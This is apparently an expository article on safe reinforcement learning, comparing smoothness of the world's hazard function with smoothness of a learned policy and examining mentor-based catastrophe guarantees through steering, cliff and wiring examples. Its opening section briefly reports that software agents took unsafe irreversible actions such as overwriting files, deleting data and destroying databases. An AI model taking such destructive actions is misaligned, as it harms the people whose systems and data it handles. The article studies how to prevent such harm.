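# Smoothness of the world's hazard function versus smoothness of a learned neural policy

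## The two assumptions and the guarantees that rest on them

In the theory of safe machine learning, a smoothness assumption is the premise that what holds in one situation roughly holds in similar ones. Researchers use it to prove that an AI agent can learn a task while causing few or no catastrophes, meaning errors that nobody can repair afterwards. The assumption can be about the world, so that the chance of catastrophe changes gradually from one situation to the next, or about the agent, so that its actions change gradually from one input to the next. Both are called Lipschitz continuity, which makes them easy to confuse, but they concern different functions, and one can be true while the other is false.

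At each time step, the agent meets a situation x and takes an action a. The situation is encoded as a list of numbers, such as speeds and distances for a vehicle or test results for a patient, and this encoding determines how far apart two situations are. The agent's policy π, often a trained neural network, maps every situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. The hazard function h(x,a) is the probability that taking action a in situation x causes a catastrophe at that step. Papers often use the complement, μ(x,a) = 1 − h(x,a), which is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step. The hazard function has a value for every action, including those no sensible agent would take, and retraining the agent does not change it. The agent's own risk in x is h(x,π(x)).

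Catastrophes in this sense can be quite small. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) use the word for any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle. Software agents already do harm of this kind. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), 75% of the agents' unsafe actions were irreversible, and the most common unsafe actions were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases.

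### Why trial and error fails

Most learning algorithms improve by trial and error. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of how this breaks down when errors are permanent. An agent earns a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it falls into a trap, a state it can never leave and where the reward is always 0. A twin environment is identical except that a and b are swapped. An agent with no information about which environment it is in must still choose a first action. If it picks a with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in the original environment and with probability p in the twin. Either p or 1 − p is at least a half, so in at least one of the environments the agent loses, on average, at least half of the available reward. A better algorithm would not help, because there are no data before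 the first action. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Exploring for longer increases the risk of disaster. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies asymptotically optimal agents, whose performance in any computable environment eventually approaches the best achievable from their current position. An agent can only meet that standard by trying everything again and again. The paper proves that if near-maximal reward forever is not achievable, such an agent will with probability 1 end up either destroyed or incapacitated, where "incapacitated" means that it no longer has any real opportunity to get itself destroyed. An agent in a trap still counts as optimal if it can do no better from there.

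Much of the standard theory assumes that mistakes can be undone or that the harm they do is limited. Some results assume that the environment resets after every episode. Others assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that rewards are bounded, which limits the loss from any single step. These assumptions are reasonable for a board game but fit a self-driving car badly, because good driving after a crash does not undo the crash.

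A learner that faces permanent errors therefore needs outside information. It might start out knowing the safety rule, or an action that is always safe, such as doing nothing. Or it might have a mentor, a supervisor with a fixed policy π^m who, when asked, shows the action they would take. But in a rich environment the learner will probably never meet exactly the same situation twice, so advice about one situation is useless without some reason to apply it to others, which smoothness assumptions provide.

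### What a finite-catastrophe guarantee promises

Suppose an agent runs for T steps, and let h_t be the chance of catastrophe at step t given that none has happened yet. By the chain rule of probability, the agent's chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the per-step survival chances μ_t = 1 − h_t. The steps need not be independent, because each h_t is already conditional on survival so far. Two elementary inequalities pin the product down:

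$$1-\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t \;\le\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t) \;\le\; e^{-\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t}.$$

The left-hand inequality means that the chance of at least one catastrophe is at most the sum of the hazards. The right-hand one means that survival is very unlikely when that sum is large. If the hazard is 0.001 per step, the hazards over 100 steps sum to 0.1, and the chance of survival is about 90%. Over 10,000 steps they sum to 10, and the chance of survival is about 1 in 22,000.

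When a catastrophe does not end the run, as when a fleet loses one vehicle and the others keep driving, the sum of the hazards is the expected number of catastrophes. If that sum is finite over an endless run, then with probability 1 only finitely many catastrophes happen.

Guarantees based on asking for help compare the agent with its mentor, and so they bound the excess

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[h(x_t,a_t)-h(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))\bigr].$$

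A finite-catastrophe guarantee is a proof that the expected value of R_T stays below a fixed bound however large T is. In the strongest versions, the expected value shrinks to zero as T grows. Because R_T compares the agent with the mentor, the guarantee will still hold if the mentor's own actions carry a hazard of 0.001 at every step and catastrophes continue at that rate. In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, Plaut and colleagues therefore argue that high-stakes applications should use a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such mentor exists it may be better not to build the application.

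Their main objective is the product, expressed as the logarithm of the mentor's survival chance minus the logarithm of the agent's. Using this gap instead of R_T makes little difference in practice. When the mentor is at least as safe as the agent at every step, the logarithmic gap is at least R_T and at most R_T divided by the agent's worst single-step survival chance. If that worst chance is 0.9, the two measures agree to within about 11%.

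The total can shrink to zero as T grows because T is the planned length of the run. An agent that will run for a million steps can set its level of caution differently, from the first step, than one that will run for a thousand. Within any one run the total never falls, because its terms are non-negative (assuming the mentor is at least as safe as the agent), but longer planned runs end with smaller totals.

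Ordinary learning guarantees are much weaker than this. They require only that the average error per step go to zero, and a typical bound on the total error over T steps is of order √T. Suppose the errors are catastrophes and the hazard is 1/√T at every step. At T = 100 the hazard is 0.1, the expected number of catastrophes is 10, and the chance of avoiding them all is 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000. At T = 10,000 the hazard has fallen to 0.01, but the expected number has risen to 100. This agent is still learning well by the usual standard, because its average error goes to zero as T grows. Even if the hazard at step t is 0.1/t, the total grows without limit, though only logarithmically, whereas a hazard of 0.1/t² adds up to less than 0.165 over infinitely many steps. The average is a good measure for ordinary reward, and when Plaut and colleagues turn from catastrophe to reward in *Safe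 Learning*, they require only that the average error go to zero.

### Steepness and switches

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between the change in its output and the change in its input, taken over all pairs of inputs:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

Suppose the chance of skidding on a certain bend is 0.10 at 60 km/h, 0.12 at 70 and 0.30 at 80. The chance rises by an average of 0.002 per km/h between 60 and 70, 0.018 between 70 and 80, and 0.010 between 60 and 80. If no other pair of speeds gives a higher rate of change, the Lipschitz constant is 0.018, and the chance of skidding at 81 km/h is at most 0.318.

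The constant depends on the encoding. With speed in metres per second, the same bend has a constant of about 0.065. A finite constant means little by itself, because a probability can never change by more than 1, so a constant of L gives no information about situations more than 1/L apart. "Smooth" will therefore mean that the constant is small at the scale that matters. This definition doesn't require the function to be differentiable, so a smooth function may have corners.

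Steepness is also separate from how often a function changes direction or a policy switches action, though "jagged" can mean either. Suppose a vehicle brakes when an obstacle is less than 50 metres away and drives on otherwise. If 0 stands for braking and 1 for driving on, the policy jumps by a full unit between situations that can be arbitrarily close together, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Yet it switches only once, and the 50-metre threshold describes it fully. A policy that steers by 0.001·sin(1000x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but switches between left and right about 318 times per unit of distance.

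Learning theory has its own measures of how complex the switching in a class of policies can be. The VC dimension of a class of two-action policies is the largest number of situations on which the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. For policies that brake below some threshold distance and drive on above it, the VC dimension is 1, even though every policy in the class that switches at all has an infinite Lipschitz constant. The Littlestone dimension is a stricter measure, suited to an adversary who chooses each situation based on what has happened so far, and it is infinite for the same class. Plaut and colleagues show in *Avoiding Catastrophe* that a hazard function can also have a gentle slope while the safe action switches arbitrarily often.

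### A claim about h and a claim about π

With these definitions the two assumptions look like this. The hazard is smooth if there is a small constant L_h such that, for every action a and all situations x and x′,

$$|h(x,a)-h(x',a)|\le L_h\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The policy is smooth if there is a small constant L_π such that, for all x and x′,

$$\|\pi(x)-\pi(x')\|\le L_\pi\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The condition on the hazard holds the action fixed and varies the situation, with the same constant for all actions. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the general definition of this uniform version. The condition on the policy does not involve danger. If the policy outputs probabilities over actions, the left-hand side becomes a distance between probability distributions. This is usually the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be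 moved to turn one distribution into the other.

Several papers on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, state the two conditions separately. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has separate numbered assumptions for the environment and the policy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) likewise uses separate constants for rewards, transitions between states, and the policy. But the conditions are related. According to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), a smooth environment always has a smooth policy that comes within any chosen margin ε of the best reward, although the permitted Lipschitz constant grows in proportion to 1/ε. This result shows only that such a policy exists, and training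 may well find a different one.

The two constants also have different origins. L_h depends on physics, medicine and other people's behaviour, and nobody can measure it directly, because an observer sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. L_π depends on the network and its training, and anyone with access to the weights can at least bound it. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) gives the standard argument that if the weights are bounded and the activation functions are Lipschitz, the whole network is Lipschitz, with a constant no larger than the product of the layers' constants. It is therefore easy to show that L_π is finite, but ten layers with a constant of 3 each give a bound of 59,049, which is too large to be useful at ordinary scales.

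If the hazard function is smooth, an action that is safe in one situation is close to safe in similar situations. For example, if an action has zero hazard in one situation and L_h = 2, its hazard is at most 0.02 in any situation within a distance of 0.01. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) relies on a condition of this type. It assumes that the agent starts in a set of safe states and that an unknown function with a known Lipschitz constant measures how safe every other state is. A state is safe if the function's value there is at or above a threshold. If the constant is 2 and a state's value is 0.3 above the threshold, every state within 0.15 of it must also be safe. The mentor guarantees rest on a related condition, the local generalization assumption.

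The inference weakens with distance, and far from anything familiar the Heaven or Hell problem returns. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent without a mentor that can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit, which means running a policy it learned earlier. The reward from committing is Lipschitz with constant L and positive at the origin, which represents familiar inputs. Suppose the reward from committing is always 1 in one world and 1 − L‖x‖ in another. Both worlds meet the assumption, and they agree exactly at the origin. Far from the origin, committing is right in the first world but ruinous in the second, and the agent cannot find out which world it is in without committing. Liaw and Plaut prove that if all inputs lie at a distance equal to the length of the run, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss goes to zero.

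Committing means running a trained policy, so the reward from committing depends both on how good each action is and on which action the policy picks. The Lipschitz condition uses one constant to cover both, so it could fail because either the world or the policy is not smooth enough.

### A steering example

A simple vehicle makes it possible to vary the policy while the world stays fixed. An obstacle lies ahead, centred at lateral position 0. The vehicle approaches at lateral position x, somewhere between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and its controller adds a steering move a, also between −1 and 1, so that it passes the obstacle at position x + a. It hits the obstacle with probability

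$$h(x,a)=\max\bigl(0,\;1-2|x+a|\bigr).$$

A vehicle that arrives dead centre is certain to crash. The chance of a crash is 0.5 at a quarter of a unit off centre and zero at half a unit or more. If the vehicle goes straight on, with a = 0, the hazard is 0.8 at x = 0.1 and 0.6 at x = 0.2, so it changes by 0.2 over a distance of 0.1, a ratio of 2. No pair of positions gives a higher ratio, so the Lipschitz constant in x is 2. It is also 2 in a, because the formula depends on x and a only through their sum.

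The hazard function is fixed before anyone builds a controller. One engineer might choose a = x/2, a policy with Lipschitz constant 0.5. Another might steer hard right (a = 1) whenever x is zero or more and hard left (a = −1) otherwise. This second policy jumps by 2 at the centre line, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. L_h is 2 with either controller. From x = 0.1, moving at least 0.4 to the right or at least 0.6 to the left removes the hazard completely. From x = 0, the vehicle has to move at least 0.5, in either direction.

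## How a hazard and a policy combine into risk

A vehicle that arrives slightly further to the left than last time faces a different risk for two reasons. The same steering move has a different chance of hitting the obstacle, and the controller may pick a different move. A smooth hazard limits how much the risk of a fixed move can change, but not how much the move itself changes.

### The composition inequality

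To separate the two effects, change one thing at a time. The vehicle starts in situation x with action π(x). Keep that action while the situation changes to x′, then stay in x′ and replace the action with π(x′). The total change in risk is at most the sum of the changes in these two steps:

$$|h(x,\pi(x))-h(x',\pi(x'))|\le |h(x,\pi(x))-h(x',\pi(x))|+|h(x',\pi(x))-h(x',\pi(x'))|.$$

The smoothness of the hazard bounds the step with the fixed action by L_h times the distance. For the other step, let L_a be the Lipschitz constant of the hazard in the action, so that |h(x,a) − h(x,a′)| ≤ L_a‖a − a′‖ in every situation. Then

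$$|h(x,\pi(x))-h(x',\pi(x'))|\le L_h\,\|x-x'\|+L_a\,\|\pi(x)-\pi(x')\|.$$

If the policy also has a Lipschitz constant, L_π, the risk has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_h + L_a·L_π. Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010) prove this for the long-run value of a policy in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*. They use one constant L for both situations and actions, so the bound is L(1 + L_π). The course notes *Lipschitz MDPs* extend the proof to randomised policies by replacing the distance between actions with the Wasserstein distance between action distributions.

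In the steering example, L_h and L_a are both 2. With the controller a = x/2, moving the vehicle from x = 0.1 to x = 0.2 lowers the risk from 0.7 to 0.4. The new position accounts for 0.2 of this drop and the new action for 0.1. The inequality gives a bound of 2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.3, so it is exact here. It is often far from exact, because the two effects can cancel. With the controller a = −x, for example, they cancel completely, and the risk is perfectly smooth but equal to 1 everywhere because the vehicle always steers into the centre of the obstacle.

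Many agents choose from a short list of actions with no meaningful distance between them, such as braking or driving on. If the policy picks the same action in x and x′, only the L_h term remains. If it picks different actions, the switch can change the hazard in x′ by at most the action gap, which is the difference between the hazard of the worst action there and that of the best:

$$G(x')=\max_a h(x',a)-\min_a h(x',a).$$

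The bound is then L_h‖x − x′‖ + G(x′). Switching the action before the situation replaces G(x′) with G(x), so the bound holds with the smaller of the two gaps.

Suppose the vehicle can only steer hard right (a = 1) or hard left (a = −1). At x = 0.9, hard right is safe, but hard left brings the vehicle to −0.1, where it crashes with probability 0.8, so the gap in crash probability between the two moves is 0.8. At x = 0.3, both moves clear the obstacle, so the gap is zero.

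Papers on reinforcement learning usually define the action gap as the difference in value between the best action and the second best, as *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) does. With only two actions, this is also the difference between the best and the worst. With more, a safety bound must use the worst action, since a faulty policy might pick any of them. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes a trade-off under the usual definition: the smaller the gap, the more easily an agent confuses the two actions, but the less it loses by doing so. This is somewhat reassuring if the agent estimates how good each action is and takes the best, but it has little bearing on a policy that goes wrong for other reasons.

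### Why the safest policy can jump

Let m(x) be the smallest hazard that any action achieves in x. This function is as smooth as the hazard itself. To see why, let a′ be the safest action in x′. The agent could also take a′ in x, so

$$m(x)\le h(x,a')\le h(x',a')+L_h\|x-x'\|=m(x')+L_h\|x-x'\|.$$

Swapping x and x′ in the same argument gives |m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L_h‖x − x′‖. The bound does not depend on L_a or L_π, so it holds however abruptly the safest action changes.

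A policy that always takes the safest action can therefore jump from one action to another while its risk stays smooth, because it switches only where the two actions are equally hazardous. Suppose hard left is safest just to one side of some point and hard right is safest just to the other. The hazards of both moves change continuously, so they must be equal at that point. With more than two actions, the two that the policy switches between must still be equally hazardous there, but a third may be far worse.

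Rachelson and Lagoudakis use this to calculate how far from the current situation the best action stays best. If its hazard is lower than every other action's by a margin Δ, it remains the safest choice within a distance of Δ/(2L). Moving a distance d can raise its hazard by at most Ld and lower another action's by at most Ld, so the margin shrinks by at most 2Ld. With a margin of 0.2 and L = 2, the safest action stays the same within a distance of 0.05. Their learning algorithm uses this radius to skip situations whose best action it has already determined.

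In "bang-bang" control, a pattern familiar to control engineers, the best policy always applies full force in one direction or the other. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) constructs tasks of this general kind, where the best achievable value is locally Lipschitz with a known kink and the best policy may jump. Because the solution is known in advance, a researcher can tell whether a kink in a learned value function is real or an artefact of training.

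### Three ways to steer round the obstacle

The steering example shows that smooth and jagged policies can perform very differently under the same smooth hazard. The vehicle is safe whenever x + a is at least 0.5 away from zero.

If the controller steers hard right when x ≥ 0 and hard left otherwise, the vehicle always passes at least a full unit from the centre, so its risk is zero everywhere. The action jumps by 2 at the centre line, so the version of the inequality with L_a allows the risk to change by 4 there, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. In the action-gap version, the switch adds nothing to the bound, because both hard moves are safe near the centre and the action gap there is zero.

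Suppose the action is a continuous function of the position, with no randomness. The vehicle passes the obstacle at g(x) = x + π(x). Since no steering move is larger than 1, g(−1) is at most zero and g(1) is at least zero. Because g is continuous, it must equal zero at some position from −1 to 1, where the vehicle is certain to crash into the centre of the obstacle. More training would only move this position or narrow the region around it where the vehicle crashes.

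Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, makes the same argument about a driver approaching a tree in the middle of the road. A driver who keeps up speed and must pass to the left or the right will hit the tree from some starting positions. Lamport considers two ways out. The first is to decide in advance always to pass on the right, but that fails when the tree is at the right-hand edge of the road. In the steering example, a = 1 fails at x = −1 for the same reason. But if the vehicle only approached between −0.5 and 0.5, a = 1 would be safe for every approach, with a Lipschitz constant of zero. The second is to slow down according to how close the car will come to the tree, and stop before hitting it. This works because braking connects the safe moves on the left with those on the right. The impossibility therefore depends on the range of approaches and the available actions as well as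 on the policy.

Zou, Lyu and colleagues prove a general version in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Suppose the possible starting states include a loop around an obstacle, and the goal region has no obstacle inside it. A continuous policy moves the whole loop to the goal without tearing it, so at some moment part of the loop must pass through the obstacle. If the starting states do not surround the obstacle, a continuous policy may be able to stay safe by always passing on the same side, though it would earn less reward.

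In simulation, policies from two standard learning algorithms steered left from the left of the road and right from the right, but went nearly straight on from the middle. In a second task, the policies had to choose between speeding up and giving way to a crossing vehicle, and again blended the two near the point where the choice switches. A mobile robot travelling at 0.3 m/s under a continuous policy avoided a square obstacle when it started from the side and hit it when it started from the centre. The robot trials show that the fatal position exists in practice, but they don't give a crash rate.

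Zou and colleagues' remedy is a policy that can jump from one action to another. The network outputs several candidate actions with a weight for each, and the vehicle takes the candidate with the largest weight. They cap the network's Lipschitz constant during training, so the jumps come from switching candidates rather than from a very steep output. Bounding the slope of a network therefore does not bound the slope of the policy if the policy then selects the candidate with the largest weight.

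A continuous network can also approximate the switching rule with a steep slope. Let a = kx, cut off at −1 and 1. If approaches are uniform between −1 and 1, the average risk is 1/(4(1 + k)), which is about 17% for k = 0.5 and 0.25% for k = 99. The average goes to zero as k grows, while the risk at the centre stays at 1. This fits a result in *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) that networks can approximate an optimal policy with jumps, provided that the system lands exactly on a jump with probability zero. Even a small average risk adds up over a long run. With k = 99, the expected number of crashes over 10,000 approaches is 25, and reducing it to 0.01 requires a slope of about 250,000.

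Suppose a randomised policy steers the vehicle hard right with probability 0 when x ≤ −0.5, x + 0.5 when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, and 1 when x ≥ 0.5. Otherwise it steers hard left. The vehicle never crashes, because hard right is safe from −0.5 upwards and hard left is safe up to 0.5. The policy is also smooth as a map from positions to distributions over actions. Moving a distance d changes the probability of going right by at most d, and the two actions are 2 apart, so the Wasserstein distance between the two action distributions is at most 2d and L_π = 2.

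The average action under this policy is 2x near the centre. A vehicle that took the average instead of drawing from the distribution would go straight on at x = 0 and crash. So "smooth policy" could mean that the action changes gradually or that the distribution over actions does. The randomised rule is equivalent to drawing a random threshold between −0.5 and 0.5 and applying the switching rule there. Each draw still has a jump, but its position varies.

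The literature can seem to disagree about whether randomness solves the problem. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) starts from the known result that on a bounded domain with obstacles, no smooth control law can bring the system to its target from every starting point. It avoids this limit by adding noise, so that the system reaches the target in a probabilistic sense. Lamport, however, argues that random vibrations are as likely to keep a ball balanced on a knife edge as to knock it off.

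The steering example is consistent with both views. Shifting the centre of the steep controller (k = 99) by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 on each approach lowers the worst risk at any position from 100% to about 0.5%. The average risk is still 0.25%, as Lamport's argument suggests. To remove the risk altogether, the vehicle has to make a clean choice between left and right. Lamport doubts that any physical device can do this perfectly in a fixed time, since physical devices are continuous. Computer circuits have the same problem, and engineers allow a little extra time because the chance of an unfinished decision falls exponentially as that time increases.

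If the only actions are left and right, a continuous deterministic policy on an interval can never switch between them, because there is no action in between. It must always go left or always go right. For agents with discrete actions, a useful smoothness condition therefore has to apply to the probabilities of the actions, or to the scores from which the agent picks the largest.

### A smooth hazard with a faulty policy

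The switching rule is jagged but safe, and a small fault can make it dangerous. Suppose it works as before except on a band of width 0.001 around x = 0.3, where the vehicle steers straight into the obstacle. Since L_h is still 2, the hazard of any fixed action changes by at most 0.002 across the band. But the policy's action changes from 1 to about −0.3 on entering the band, which raises the risk from 0 to 1.

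If approaches are uniform between −1 and 1, the vehicle lands in the band with probability 0.0005. It survives 1,000 approaches with probability 0.9995^1000, or about 61%, and 10,000 approaches with probability 0.7%. A random test of 1,000 cases also misses the band 61% of the time, because passing it is equivalent to surviving 1,000 approaches. A 95% chance of finding the fault requires about 6,000 cases.

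Zou and colleagues ran into this problem with their continuous policies. The starting positions that led to a collision filled a strip less than a centimetre wide, and one of the continuous policies appeared to satisfy the safety constraints when evaluated from random starts. They suggest that this is why earlier work missed the problem.

A small enough bound on the policy's slope would make the fault easier to find by testing. For a continuous policy to drop from 1 to −0.3 and return within a width of 0.001, it must change by 1.3 over a distance of 0.0005, which takes a slope of at least 2,600. The bound of 59,049 for the earlier ten-layer network is too loose to rule this out, whatever slopes trained networks have in practice. If the slope near x = 0.3 were at most 5, the same dip would be at least 0.52 wide. At that width, the vehicle would crash in about 5% of all approaches, and 100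 random tests would miss the fault only 0.5% of the time. Evenly spaced tests could also rule out faults between the tested points.

A slope bound therefore makes an error easier to find but does not rule it out. It also makes an undetected error worse, because more approaches fall within a wide dip than a narrow one. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) notes that a single Lipschitz constant for the whole input space cannot suit every region and may exclude the optimal policy. Here, a global limit of 5 would forbid the harmless switch at the centre line. The controller a = 5x, clipped to [−1, 1], meets this limit but crashes in about 4% of approaches.

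### Risk over many steps

The composition inequality covers a single step. Over many steps, a small difference between two situations can grow, so the long-run risk may be much less smooth than the risk at each step. Rachelson and Lagoudakis give a condition under which it stays smooth. Let γ be a discount factor, which gives less weight to later steps, and let L_p be the Lipschitz constant of the transitions, which limits how far apart the next situations can be. Let L_r be the constant for the reward or hazard at one step. If γL_p(1 + L_π) is below 1, the long-run value, as a function of the situation and the first action, has a Lipschitz constant of at most

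$$\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_p(1+L_\pi)}.$$

With γ = 0.9, L_p = 1 and L_r = 2, this bound is 20 for a policy that never changes its action and about 36 for L_π = 0.05. At L_π = 0.12 the condition fails, so the value might still be smooth but the theorem no longer guarantees it. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) shows that the world alone can make a long-run value such as risk non-Lipschitz. In its example, only one action is available, so L_π = 0, and the environment is Lipschitz at each step, but the long-run value is not.

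A smooth policy can also be a handicap over many steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study agents that learn by copying an expert's demonstrations. They prove that a smooth deterministic policy learned this way can make larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even if the expert is smooth and small disturbances to the system die out by themselves. The result does not apply if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations.

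A simplified version of the problem shows why jumps in a policy can help. The agent must keep a number x near zero. At each step x becomes either 1.5x + u or −1.5x + u, where u is the agent's action, and the agent does not know which. Near zero, a smooth policy that takes no action at x = 0 is approximately u = kx for some constant k. Each step then multiplies the error by 1.5 + k or −1.5 + k, and at least one of these factors has a magnitude of 1.5 or more. An initial error of 0.001 can therefore grow to 0.13 in 12 steps.

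Simchowitz and colleagues describe a jagged policy that does much better. It divides the values of x around zero into bands, each extending nine times as far from zero as the one inside it, and alternates between u = 1.5x and u = −1.5x from band to band. The right choice cancels x exactly. If the policy makes the wrong choice, x triples at each step until it enters the next band, after at most two steps, and there the policy switches to the right one. The error therefore grows at most ninefold and reaches zero within three steps.

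Choosing between 1.5x and −1.5x by a coin toss at every step also works with high probability. The average action is then always zero, so it is smooth. Simchowitz and colleagues class the distribution over actions as non-smooth, but it is smooth by the Lipschitz definition, with a constant of 1.5.

### The four combinations

Smooth and jagged hazards can each occur with smooth and jagged policies.

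| Hazard | Policy | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Smooth | Obstacle, with a = x/2 | Changes gradually, but reaches 1 at the centre |
| Smooth | Jagged | Obstacle, with the switching rule | Zero, or 1 inside a faulty band |
| Jagged | Smooth | Cliff edge, driving half the remaining distance | Zero |
| Jagged | Jagged | Devices with unpredictable wiring and a lookup table | Zero if the table is correct |

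In the cliff example, a robot stands x metres from the edge and drives a metres towards it. It falls if a is greater than x, so for a fixed a the hazard jumps from 0 to 1 as x drops below a. The policy a = x/2 has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 and never falls. Its safety depends on driving the right distance, since a robot that drives x/2 + 0.1 falls whenever it starts less than 0.2 metres from the edge. Advice also transfers badly between nearby positions, because a robot that drives half a metre is safe if it starts 0.51 metres from the edge but falls if it starts 0.49 metres away.

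In the wiring example, a robot disarms explosive devices by cutting a red or a blue wire. The serial number determines the right colour, but follows no pattern, so the hazard of cutting red can jump from 0 to 1 between consecutive numbers. A policy that looks up each number in the manufacturer's table switches colours just as often and is safe. The answer for one device doesn't help predict the answer for the next, unless someone finds a better encoding, such as the circuit diagram, in which devices with similar descriptions need the same cut.

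Jagged cases also arise in ordinary problems. Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2023) show in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* that the long-run values of actions are not Lipschitz in many typical reinforcement learning problems. They propose a weaker, coarse-grained definition of smoothness that applies more widely.

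## What guarantees based on asking for help require

In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, Plaut and colleagues assume that a mentor's answers carry over between nearby situations. They call this assumption local generalization. It holds if there is a constant L such that, for all situations x and x′,

$$|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The first term is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in x with the mentor's own action for x, and the second is that chance with an action borrowed from x′. Since μ = 1 − h, the inequality limits how much hazard the borrowed action can add. With L = 1, an action borrowed from a distance of 0.01 adds at most 0.01 to the hazard. The hazard function may change from one time step to the next, as long as the same L holds at every step.

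### Two actions in one situation

Local generalization compares two actions in the same situation x, whereas smoothness of the hazard function limits how much the hazard can change when the action stays fixed and the situation varies. Local generalization therefore depends on both the hazard and the mentor, and changing the mentor can make it fail even if the world stays the same.

If the mentor takes the same action in x and x′, the left-hand side is zero, so the condition only restricts pairs of situations in which the mentor acts differently. With two actions, the left-hand side for such a pair is the action gap G(x). Local generalization then means that G(x) is at most L times the distance from x to the nearest situation where the mentor takes the other action. The mentor can therefore switch actions only where the choice hardly matters, and the gap can grow with distance from the switch.

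This does not require a smooth hazard. Suppose the mentor always brakes. Then π^m(x) = π^m(x′) for all x and x′, and the condition holds with any L, even if the hazard of braking jumps between 0 and 1 from one metre to the next. An agent that always brakes will match this mentor exactly and will therefore have the same catastrophes.

A less extreme case is a road with sharp-edged patches of ice that add 0.05 to the hazard of every action. The hazard has no finite Lipschitz constant, but the extra 0.05 appears in both terms and cancels. Abrupt changes in danger don't harm local generalization if they affect all actions equally.

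A smooth hazard is not sufficient either. Suppose that in every situation action A has a hazard of 0 and action B has a hazard of 0.5. Neither hazard varies with x, so L_h = 0, the smoothest possible. The mentor takes A when x is negative and B otherwise. An agent that copies B from a nonnegative x to a nearby negative x faces a hazard of 0.5 where the mentor faces none. If the two situations are a distance δ apart, the left-hand side is 0.5, so L must be at least 0.5/δ. That is 500 at δ = 0.001, and no finite L works for every δ.

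### A smooth hazard with an optimal mentor

The mentor in this last case chooses B where A is safer. If the mentor always takes the safest action, a smooth hazard is enough, and Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization then holds with L = 2L_h. Let d be the distance between x and x′. In terms of hazard, the proof is

$$\begin{aligned}h(x,\pi^m(x'))&\le h(x',\pi^m(x'))+L_h d\\&\le h(x',\pi^m(x))+L_h d\\&\le h(x,\pi^m(x))+2L_h d.\end{aligned}$$

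The first and third lines use the smoothness of the hazard for a fixed action. The second holds because no action is safer in x′ than the mentor's. The mentor's action is also the safest in x, so h(x,π^m(x′)) − h(x,π^m(x)) lies between 0 and 2L_h·d. The converse fails in the icy road example if the mentor's single action is always the safest.

In the steering example, a mentor who follows the switching rule (hard right when x ≥ 0, hard left otherwise) never crashes and so is optimal. From a position x ≥ 0, a borrowed hard left has a hazard of max(0, 2x − 1), and the nearest positions where the mentor steers left are just below zero, at a distance of about x. Between x = 0.5 and x = 1, the ratio of hazard to distance is at most 2 − 1/x, which rises from 0 to 1. The other side is symmetrical, so the true constant is 1, while the proposition gives 2 × 2 = 4.

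The difference arises because both moves are harmless near the centre line, and the hazard of the wrong one does not start to rise until half a unit away. The factor of 2 cannot be improved in general. If the hazard near zero were 0.5 + 2x for going left and 0.5 − 2x for going right, the safest action would switch at zero, the gap at x would be 4|x|, and the constant would be exactly 4.

Few human mentors are exactly optimal. If the mentor's action is always within η of the safest, the same argument gives a difference of at most 2L_h·d + η. The term η does not shrink with distance, so local generalization may not strictly hold, but each borrowed action still adds little hazard if η is small.

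Local generalization can also come from a smooth mentor. If the hazard has Lipschitz constant L_a in the action and the mentor's policy has constant L_π, then using the mentor's action from a situation at distance d changes the hazard by at most L_a·L_π·d, however the hazard varies with the situation. If the mentor is the controller a = x/2, then L_a = 2 and L_π = 0.5, so the constant is 1, the same as for the mentor who never crashes. Yet this mentor is certain to crash from the centre, because the constant measures how well advice transfers between situations, not whether the advice is good.

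### The algorithm

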